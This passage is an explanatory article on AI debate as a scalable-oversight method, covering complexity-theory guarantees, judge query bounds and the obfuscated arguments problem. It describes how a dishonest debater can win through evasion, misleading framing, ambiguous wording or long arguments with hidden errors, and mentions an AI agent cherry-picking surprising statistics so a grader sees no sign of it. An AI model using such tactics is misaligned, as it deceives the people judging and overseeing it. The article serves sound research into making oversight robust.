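# Safety guarantees for AI debate under computational limits, and the obfuscated arguments problem

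## How AI debate works and what a guarantee about it says

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method while at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their paper also applied computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Later papers have used this theory to prove theorems about when an honest debater wins. Each theorem depends on an assumption about how much computing the debaters can do, and the results differ a good deal with that assumption.

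### The supervision problem

Developers train AI systems largely by reward. The system produces an output, a person or a program grades it, and training makes highly graded outputs more likely. Grading is easy when a program can run test cases on code or count the score at the end of a game of Go. It is much harder for work like the example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a research project in quantitative social science that an AI agent carries out alone. One of the agent's many choices might be to compute hundreds of statistics on subgroups and then report the most surprising one. A grader who reads only the finished paper would see a striking result and no sign of how the agent found it.

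Legal drafting has the same problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. An expert would therefore have to check every passage of an AI-drafted contract to grade a single training example.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines "scalable oversight" as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. Debate is one of several proposed methods. In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to deal with misaligned superintelligent systems through character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring.

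### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. In most later papers, one debater, Alice, makes and defends a claim, and the other, Bob, challenges it. The judge decides between them with little time and computation. The judge can be a person or a model trained to predict human verdicts, which Irving and colleagues suggest because people will not have time to judge every debate.

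*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about software might go. Alice submits a large change to a program. Bob claims that one function in it returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step, claiming that the outside library it calls does not behave as Alice assumed. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge, who has read almost none of the code, now only has to look up a version number.

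The debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, and the judge relies on Bob to choose the one where Alice's case is weakest. If her case holds up there, that is evidence that the parts nobody discussed hold up too. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. But the novice can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score, and the result is some evidence of whether the move was good.

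The verdict matters mainly as a training signal. Developers would train both debaters by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system plays against copies of itself many times and shifts towards whatever has won. If the best way to win a debate is to give true answers and expose false ones, then training that finds this strategy also produces a system that gives true answers, even if neither debater was honest to begin with. In this literature, the "honest" strategy is the one that the rules of the debate (the protocol) prescribe for a debater who gives and defends the correct answer, whatever the system's motives.

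Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true with human judges as an empirical question, while the theorems prove versions of the claim within a mathematical model. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025, requires a protocol in which both debaters are honest when each plays its best response to the other, and in which this still holds when the debaters have realistic limits on their computation.

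Papers differ on whether to run the debate after training. Irving and colleagues think it is enough for the trained system to state its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, would still run the debate, without human involvement, and trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not point out a flaw.

### Human judgement as a black box

A proof has to represent the judge as a mathematical object. Irving and colleagues used an ordinary algorithm that reads a statement and returns true or false. Later papers split the judge into a simple procedure, which follows the debate and applies its rules, and an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines the oracle as a black-box function, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can see. The oracle answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. It stands for human judgement, though it could also stand for a database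 such as the web.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a plain-language account of the 2023 work, gives the example of a researcher who wants a review of the studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher instructs an AI system to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials of at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Most of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, and in the model each such decision is one query to the oracle. A review of several hundred studies requires at least several hundred queries, and a person could in principle answer all of them.

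The debaters may query the oracle too, but their queries take no human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that a debater's query represents the system's own prediction, learned in training, of what a person would say. Only the judge's queries represent questions to real people. A protocol can therefore let the debaters argue over a very long computation and still require little human supervision, provided that the judge makes few queries.

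Two consequences of this model affect everything that theorists prove with it. Nobody can write out human judgement as a program, so mathematical techniques that need to inspect the program are unavailable. Some famous results on how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful machine depend on those techniques and fail once the computation includes a black box. The theoretical case for a second, competing AI comes largely from this. The other consequence concerns the word "correct". The oracle's answers are correct by definition, so a theorem can at most promise the verdict that people would reach with unlimited time to judge every step. If people are reliably wrong about some kind of question, debate in this model will be wrong about it as well. (Some versions let the oracle answer partly at random, to allow for the noise in human judgement, but noise is a milder problem than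 bias.)

### A claim that rests on 729 facts

A claim might rest on nine subclaims, each of those on nine more, and each of those on nine facts that a person can check directly. That makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 facts, and at ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 120 hours. A fourth level would bring the number of facts to 6,561. In general, a claim that splits q ways at each of d levels rests on q^d facts. Li and colleagues treat q^d as the amount of work brute force requires, which a useful protocol has to beat.

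Recursive debate tries to do better by following a single branch. Alice lists the nine subclaims and states which are true. One subclaim, which Bob chooses in the basic version, becomes the new topic, and Alice splits it into nine more. After three such choices, the debate reaches a single fact, and the judge checks only that fact.

How the subclaims combine makes a large difference. In one variant of the example, every subclaim must be true for the claim above it to be true. This is a logical AND, as in a mathematical proof, where one false step makes the proof invalid. In the other variant, the claim is true if most of its subclaims are true, and six of the nine are, one more than needed. Li and colleagues have in mind a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field support it.

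Now suppose that Alice defends a false main claim. Under the AND rule, as few as one of the 729 facts may be false. Under the majority rule, she vouches for six subclaims and concedes three. Since the main claim is false, at most four of the nine subclaims can be true, so at least two of her six are false. Each false subclaim likewise relies on at least two false claims one level down. At least 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 facts she relies on must therefore be false, which gives a challenger more errors to find than the AND rule guarantees.

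### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory works with yes-or-no problems. Each problem is a family of questions, such as "is this number prime?" for every possible number, and theorists ask how the computation needed to answer grows as the questions get longer. Three families matter for debate.

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Testing whether a number is prime is one example, and computers do it quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Theorists use polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible".

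NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. One example is whether a number has a factor between 2 and a given limit. A single division can check a proposed factor, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding factors of large numbers.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the rules cap the number of moves. A computer can check every line of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, but the number of lines is extremely large.

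Each class contains the one before it. Irving and colleagues match the classes to methods of supervision. People who can work out the answer themselves can train a system by example, which corresponds to polynomial time. People who cannot produce a good answer but can recognise one can train by reward, which corresponds to NP. Debate is for answers that people would not recognise unaided, and it reaches all of PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

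Polynomial time is a generous standard of feasibility. A judge who checks all 729 facts, or all 6,561, may well run in polynomial time, but no developer could pay for that many checks on every training example. The later papers therefore count the judge's queries to the oracle exactly, instead of only requiring that the judge run in polynomial time.

### Completeness and soundness

A guarantee about a debate protocol has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does. In the AND version of the example, if all 729 facts are true, no choice of subclaims and no objection from Bob can make her lose. Soundness means that if the claim is false, an honest Bob wins, or wins often enough, against the Alices the theorem covers. If a single fact is false, an honest Bob has to bring the debate to that fact or find some other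 way to win.

Completeness and soundness are of little use without each other. If the judge always rules for Alice, the protocol is complete but accepts every false answer. Always ruling for Bob makes the protocol sound, but it then rejects every true answer. Soundness failures are worse for safety because they accept and reward bad answers, while completeness failures reject good ones.

The 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows the judge to make some errors. It requires the judge to accept true claims with a probability above one half and false claims with a probability below it, with a fixed gap between the two. Running the debate several times and taking the majority verdict then makes errors rare. If an honest Alice never loses, a single loss is enough to show that her claim is false, so repeating the debate can make up for weak soundness. For example, if Bob catches a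 false claim in one debate out of ten, 44 independent debates will catch it with a probability of about 99 percent.

### Comparing theorems

Theorems about debate differ in their details, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. How much computing does the honest debater need? If the honest strategy would take longer than any machine could run, training has no realistic way to find it.
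2. How much computing may the dishonest debater use? A guarantee against unlimited opponents covers every system that anyone could build. A guarantee against limited ones covers only those within the limit.
3. Which problems does the theorem cover? Some theorems need the truth of a claim to survive small error rates in its subclaims, a condition with the name stability, and say nothing in favour of a true claim that lacks it.
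4. What does the judge spend, in time and above all in queries to human judgement?
5. Does honesty win on every question, or only on average over some collection of questions? A system that is right 99 percent of the time may still be wrong every time on one rare kind of question, and a guarantee about the average does not rule this out.

A limit on computing can make a theorem stronger or weaker, depending on which debater it applies to. Suppose two theorems cover the same problems and the same unlimited opponents, but one requires an honest debater with unlimited computing and the other requires only polynomial time. The polynomial-time theorem is stronger, because an unlimited debater could also play the polynomial-time strategy. Limiting the dishonest debater instead makes a theorem weaker, because it then protects against fewer dishonest strategies. A phrase like "computationally bounded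 debaters" can refer to both limits at once, and then the net effect is not obvious.

Theorems are also harder to compare when they cover different ranges of problems. A theorem that requires less of the honest debater, but only on a narrower set of problems, is stronger on that set and guarantees nothing outside it. In the 729-fact example, a protocol might work only under the majority rule, where a lying Alice has to hide at least eight false facts. It would require much less of Bob than a protocol that also handles the AND rule, where there may be only one false fact to find. But it would provide no guarantee for mathematical proofs or any other argument in which every step has to hold.

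## The 2018 result: debaters of unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved the first theorem about AI debate in the paper that proposed the method. They assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge runs in polynomial time. Under those assumptions, every problem in PSPACE has a judge and a debate of polynomial length in which Alice argues for "yes", Bob argues for "no", and whichever of them is right can force a win.

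The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 (Alice wins) or 0 (Bob wins). Without any statements, H can solve only the problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If Alice makes one statement x, she can win whenever there is an x with H(q, x) = 1, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". A fixed number of statements gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with polynomial time and NP. If the number of statements may grow with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

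### A game with three variables

A quantified Boolean formula is a statement about variables that are each either true or false, with "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) in front of each variable. Here is a small one:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (at least one of x and y is true) and (exactly one of y and z is true)

To debate whether the formula is true, Alice sets the variables marked "there is" and Bob sets the ones marked "for every", in the order they appear. The judge then puts the three values into the formula and checks whether both conditions hold.

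Alice moves first and has to set x to true. If she set it to false, Bob would set y to false, and the first condition would fail. With x true, the first condition holds whatever Bob does. Alice then sets z to the opposite of Bob's y, so exactly one of y and z is true and she wins. The formula is therefore true, and Alice can always show it. The judge checks one of the eight possible assignments.

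Now let Alice set z first and x last, so that the formula begins ∃z ∀y ∃x. The conditions are the same, but the formula is now false. An honest Bob always wins by giving y the same value Alice gave z, which makes the second condition fail before she sets x.

The core of the proof is that, in both games, Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. The proof must also show that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula. For this, Irving and colleagues cite a textbook theorem, which is based on the idea of repeatedly splitting a long computation in half.

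### Halving a long computation

A computer with little memory can run for an enormous number of steps, but the contents of its memory at any one moment can be described briefly. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after 2^30 steps, which is about a billion. She states what the memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim is false, either the program does not get from the start to her midpoint, or it does not get from her midpoint to "yes". Bob picks one of these halves, Alice states its midpoint, and they continue. After 30 choices, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Alice is claiming that there is a midpoint such that, for either half, there is another midpoint, and so on. This claim has the same alternating form as the formula game.

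Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says four are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then claims one prime between 8 and 11 and two between 12 and 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, and she claims one prime in each half of that range. He picks 14 to 15, and she says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up to her total, so there is always a false one for Bob to choose. For all numbers of up to n bits, Bob makes n choices, and the judge does some addition and tests one number.

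Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can work out which debater can force a win by searching the possible debates, just as it would search the lines of play in Go.

### What the honest debater has to compute

The judge does very little work in these games, but the debaters may have to do a great deal. In the formula game, Alice can choose x only if she knows what will happen for every y. She can find out directly by working backwards from all eight assignments. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30, and a computer that tested a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Better algorithms skip many assignments, but every known one still takes exponential time on the hardest formulas.

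Counting primes is a milder case. According to Irving and colleagues, the best known algorithm takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of up to n bits. At 200 bits, the debate lasts 200 rounds, but Alice needs about 2^100 steps to answer the opening question honestly. Bob has a similar problem, because he has to know which of her two counts is false.

In the AND version of the 729-fact example, with exactly one false fact, Bob can lead the judge to the error in three moves if he knows where it is. The theorem assumes that he can find it. If he doesn't already know, he may have to check the 81 facts under one subclaim after another, up to nearly all 729. Debate then shifts the brute-force work from the judge to Bob. This is manageable with three levels, since an AI system could easily check 729 facts. With 20 levels, the claim would rest on about 12 quintillion facts. Bob would still need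 to make only 20 choices, but no machine could find the right ones by checking every fact. If he guessed, he would have a one in 729 chance of finding the error at three levels, and effectively none at 20.

Under the theorem, the honest debater wins on every question, even against an opponent of unlimited power, but may need unlimited power too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observed in their 2023 paper that this leaves open whether real models could carry out the honest strategy, and whether dishonest debaters gain an advantage once both sides have limits. The second problem is more serious. Trained systems might still play a weaker but fair version of the game if limits hurt both debaters equally, but if limits hurt the honest debater more, training could reward lying, as the obfuscated arguments problem suggests it might.

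### Earlier mathematics of debates

The mathematics is several decades older than the proposal. Li and colleagues trace the idea of unlimited debaters who convince a polynomial-time judge to *Alternation*, a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer about an imaginary computer that can branch into several computations at once. The computer accepts at an "existential" branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" branch only if all of them do. Chandra and colleagues proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. If Alice chooses at the existential branches and Bob at the universal ones, this result is the 2018 theorem. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems on the game.

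A single AI can reach the same class, PSPACE. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem as a result about debates in which one side plays completely at random. Alice, with unlimited power, answers random challenges, and a polynomial-time judge can still check any problem in PSPACE. Adding Bob therefore doesn't enlarge the class of problems the judge can check. But Shamir's theorem fails for computations that use a black box. The halving argument still works for them, because the judge can query the black box directly to check the one disputed step.

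Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* (1997) studies a variant in which two competing debaters each talk to the judge in private. As Gutoski and Watrous summarise in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (2004), these games cover exactly PSPACE if each debater answers a single message and both answer at the same time. If the debaters can take polynomially many turns, the games cover EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with no separate limit on memory. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. However, Feige and Kilian used algebraic techniques that do not carry over to black boxes. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, public debate between unlimited debaters can also be extended, to NEXP, by cross-examination, a rule that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020. NEXP is the class of problems where the proof of a "yes" answer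 may be exponentially long.

A third group of results limits how much the judge reads. Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) that a judge who can flip coins can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is. The judge always accepts a true claim if Alice plays well. If the claim is false, an honest Bob can get the judge to reject it with at least some fixed probability, which repetition can raise. Drucker later made these debates much shorter, with a length nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that computes the original judge's verdict. The 1995 approach appears to lead to at least cubic growth.

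Condon and her co-authors also found that even approximate answers can be hard to compute, which matters for imperfect debaters. In the game they considered, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula made of many short conditions. One tries to satisfy as many conditions as possible, and the other as few as possible. For some small fixed fraction, it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE to tell whether the first player can satisfy every condition or must leave at least that fraction unsatisfied. On the hardest of these games, even a rough estimate of who is ahead can take exponential time, so we can't safely assume that a debater who falls short of optimal play will come close to it.

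### Optimal play and trained players

Irving and colleagues wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and they did not claim that trained systems would reach all of PSPACE. They wanted to show that human supervision need not be what limits a system. In principle, the limit could instead be the capacity of the models and the developers' ability to train them. Their list of future work begins with better theoretical models, because theirs assumed a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power.

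They also said that no practical system can play optimally, so what matters is how nearly optimal debaters behave. They hoped that such debaters would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed an argument by mistake, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". Training might also not get anywhere near optimal play, and they knew of no theory implying that self-play should converge to it. In one failure they described, both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because neither is lying any more, and then one starts to lie again and wins for a while. Having each debater also play against older versions of its opponent can make this less likely, but it doesn't guarantee convergence.

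Debate also depends on debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Self-play can make them equally capable by using copies of the same model, but their tasks may still be unequal if an error is easier to hide than to find. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it produces a statement. This would change nothing for unlimited debaters, who can already work out everything about the game. Irving and colleagues thought that, for limited debaters, it would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute in front of the judge. It would not help with an error that Alice does not know about.

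Randomness causes a further problem, because the halving protocol checks a simulation by looking at one step, which works only if each step has a single correct result. If the steps are noisy, a dishonest Alice can pick the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely. The theorem still holds formally, because the question can include a fixed list of random numbers, which makes the simulation deterministic. But Irving and colleagues thought practical systems probably could not learn the resulting game, especially when small changes in the simulation grow quickly.

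The paper's only experiment did not train the debaters. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network that could not otherwise see the image. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When the players chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one wrong digit beforehand, the honest player won 88.9 percent of games. This fell to 74.4 percent when the liar could change digits during the game.

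The players chose each move by running 10,000 trial continuations and looking up the judge's response to each final position. These players are much closer to the theorem's unlimited debaters than to trained ones. The experiment is some evidence that honesty has an advantage when both players search well in a small game. It does not test whether training produces honest play, or whether honesty still has an advantage when a thorough search is impossible.

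### Counting what the judge reads

The 2018 theorem requires only that the judge run in polynomial time, which could still mean reading a very long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little the judge needs to read. They kept the unlimited debaters and considered yes-or-no questions of n bits. The judge looks up individual bits in the question or the transcript, and may choose each one based on the bits seen so far. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of lookups that allows the honest debater to always win under some protocol. The debate itself may be any length.

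If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge needs at least log₂ n lookups (the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1). Each lookup has two possible results, so the judge's choices over ℓ lookups form a tree that branches ℓ times and contains fewer than 2^ℓ places to look. Any bit of the question that is missing from the tree cannot affect the verdict. A question of a million bits therefore requires at least 20 lookups.

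Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two upper bounds for problems that a circuit can solve. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for example with AND or OR. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from the question to the output.

The number of bits the judge reads is at most the circuit's depth plus one. Suppose Alice claims the output is 0 and the last gate is an AND. If she is right, at least one of its two inputs must be 0, and she points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate, her claim requires both of that gate's inputs to be 0, so Bob points to one that he says is 1. They continue down through the circuit until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads their directions, one bit per level, and then the bit they reached.

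For the size bound, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number in log₂(size) lookups, then checks the gate by looking up its value and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(size) + 3 lookups. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000 requires up to 1,001 lookups by the first method and 23 by the second. The paper calls the second method cross-examination too.

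The main theorem applies cross-examination to the judge. It starts with a debate from the 2018 theorem, in which the judge runs in polynomial time. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's entire computation, and Bob points to a wrong step. A new judge checks only that step. Since the old judge's computation has polynomial size, the new judge needs a number of lookups proportional to log n.

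The converse is also true. A judge who makes so few lookups can reach only polynomially many places, so the debaters can drop the rounds that the judge never reads, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge does. Debate with O(log n) lookups can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer advice of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of a given length, and here that advice is the judge's table.

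Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes only around 20 lookups, however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower bound for such questions. The upper bound they prove depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that size grew as the square of the number of bits, n, the circuit would have a trillion gates and the upper bound would be 43 lookups. This is still tiny, and it may be very hard to show that any feasible problem needs many more lookups than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 lookups would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n.

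Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that earlier work had not analysed how often the judge must consult the transcript. That may be true of research on AI safety, but Condon and her co-authors had shown in 1995 that a judge who flips coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of the transcript. The two results are compatible because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count lookups in the question, while the 1995 result does not. On their count, flipping coins barely helps, because a judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 lookups.

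They leave open whether the amount the judge reads can stay logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power. Their protocols suggest that it can when the problem has a circuit of feasible size that both debaters know. Neither debater then needs unlimited power, because Alice can evaluate every gate, and Bob can do the same and compare. For the harder problems in PSPACE, the debaters must first play the 2018 debate, which again requires an exponential search for good moves, however little the judge reads.

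Cross-examining the judge also requires Alice to know the judge's program, since she has to write out its computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as another open problem, because a judge that is a large language model may be opaque to the debaters, and a person certainly is. Their model also has no human-judgement oracle. In each of its 20 or 43 lookups, the judge reads a bit from a text, and its final check is whether one logic gate is correct. The number of questions a person would have to answer is a separate count, which the work on doubly-efficient debate, where honest debaters need only polynomial time, addresses directly.

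## The obfuscated arguments problem

The 2018 theorem relies on an honest debater who can find the error in any false argument. In 2019, a team at OpenAI began to test debate with human debaters and judges, whose computing power is limited. The team found several ways to win a debate dishonestly and changed the rules to stop most of them, but it had no fix for one. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with an error somewhere in it, and the honest debater could be certain that the conclusion was false but unable to find the error.

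### Debates about physics problems

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first part of the project in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. A judge who knew much less physics tried to pick the right answer. The researchers wanted the gap between debaters and judge to resemble the gap between a very capable AI system and the person who supervises it.

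Most of the debate questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The researchers dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

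At first, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the transcripts. These workers tended to rush, so the researchers switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The researchers then gave up on statistical comparisons and set a higher target, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They mostly ran debates internally to find out what was going wrong.

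In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, asking people to try to break the team's rules. She also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters for several hours a week. If a small pilot turned up no serious problems, the team would probably bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

The project also recruited judges through Positly, a service for online studies, but many were inattentive. The researchers therefore accepted only people who took a test and answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected judges who could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard.

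### Evasion, framing and draws

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid the weak part of an argument. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

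Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with a form of recursive debate. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and lists objections to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The team tested the rules in the worst case by letting the dishonest debater choose the topic.

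A dishonest debater could also frame the problem misleadingly, by splitting it up in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true. This worked especially well when the honest debater had to attack the argument without presenting their own, so the new rules required both debaters to argue for their answers at the same time. A later version added a question to every round: which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in that round? If the claims are true but don't support the conclusion, the honest debater can make this question the next topic.

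The team also needed debates to end. When debaters were randomly selected to pick the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and never reach one that the judge could settle. So the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), an honest debater who knows where the error is can give up points several times, expose the error and recover those points, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points without finding an error.

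The last of these changes was to how the judge scores probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whichever figure turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. The team instead used a logarithmic score, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's figure over the other's. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating loses points on average.

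### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, or only the ice. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant only the ice if the honest debater disputed the increase, and the ice together with the air if the honest debater disputed the spilling. The honest debater could not reliably explain this trick in a few hundred characters to a judge who saw only one part of the argument at a time.

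Cross-examination allows a debater to question an earlier copy of the opponent. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of it as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no knowledge of which step has since come under attack, so it cannot pick the more convenient meaning. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false on that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge a contradiction. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes. (This differs from the method of the same name for circuits.)

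Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters replay the debate from an earlier round. In the other, which the team hadn't tried, each debater has a teammate who sees only the earlier part of the debate and answers in place of the copy.

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends what unlimited debaters can prove from PSPACE to NEXP. In the halving protocol, if the computer's memory is too large for the judge to read, Alice can only describe the midpoint vaguely. Her description may fit both a memory state that follows from the start and a different one that leads to her result, so Bob can't show which half of the computation is wrong. With cross-examination, he can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate about any single bit of memory at any step. Consistent answers commit her to one complete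 computation, even though nobody writes it down. If her result is wrong, that computation contains a wrong step, and Bob can lead the debate to it.

This requires Bob to know how Alice's copies would answer. The team assumed that the debaters would be copies of one model with the same knowledge. A reader objected that each copy might spend its computation on its own side of the argument. One of the researchers replied that the debaters could also share their internal activations, so that a single model in effect plays both parts. The researchers also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. Training might therefore be unstable.

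### A debate about two pipes

The team had already run into a different kind of failure in 2019, in a debate about whether water from two pipes would squirt equally far. Barnes, who played both debaters, was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

The dishonest debater used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. They argued that pressure is lower where water flows faster, so one pipe would have higher pressure than the other, and that higher pressure makes water squirt further. Bernoulli's principle assumes that no energy is lost to friction, so Barnes believed that any valid argument for unequal distances would have to involve friction. This one didn't, but she could not say which step was wrong.

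The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway. The team didn't want to rely on this, because the judge would have to compare the overall strength of two large arguments instead of checking one small claim.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) named the problem and described it more exactly. An argument is obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is false, a few faulty steps make it invalid, and neither debater knows where those steps are. The argument must also be long enough that simple searches are unlikely to find a faulty step.

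If Alice makes an obfuscated argument, Bob knows that at least one of her steps is false, but he can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The rules let him express this uncertainty. If Alice relies on claims A and B, Bob can say that A is 50 percent likely and that B is certainly false if A is true. But the debate has to continue on one of the two claims, and he doesn't know which to choose.

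Irving and colleagues already knew that optimal play could be too hard for real debaters. The new observation in 2020 was that people could often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and that the resulting arguments were hard to tell apart from honest ones.

### Is 91 a prime number?

Computers can prove that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A theorem of Fermat implies that if an odd number n is prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation takes only nine multiplications if we square repeatedly and keep only the remainders, and it does not reveal the factors.

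Now suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. A number that is not prime has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which is about 9.5 for 91. Alice therefore makes four subclaims that would together prove her claim: that 91 has no factor from 2 to 3, none from 4 to 5, none from 6 to 7, and none from 8 to 9. Bob knows from Fermat's test that one of them is false, and he can find it by trying each possible divisor. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the third subclaim is false.

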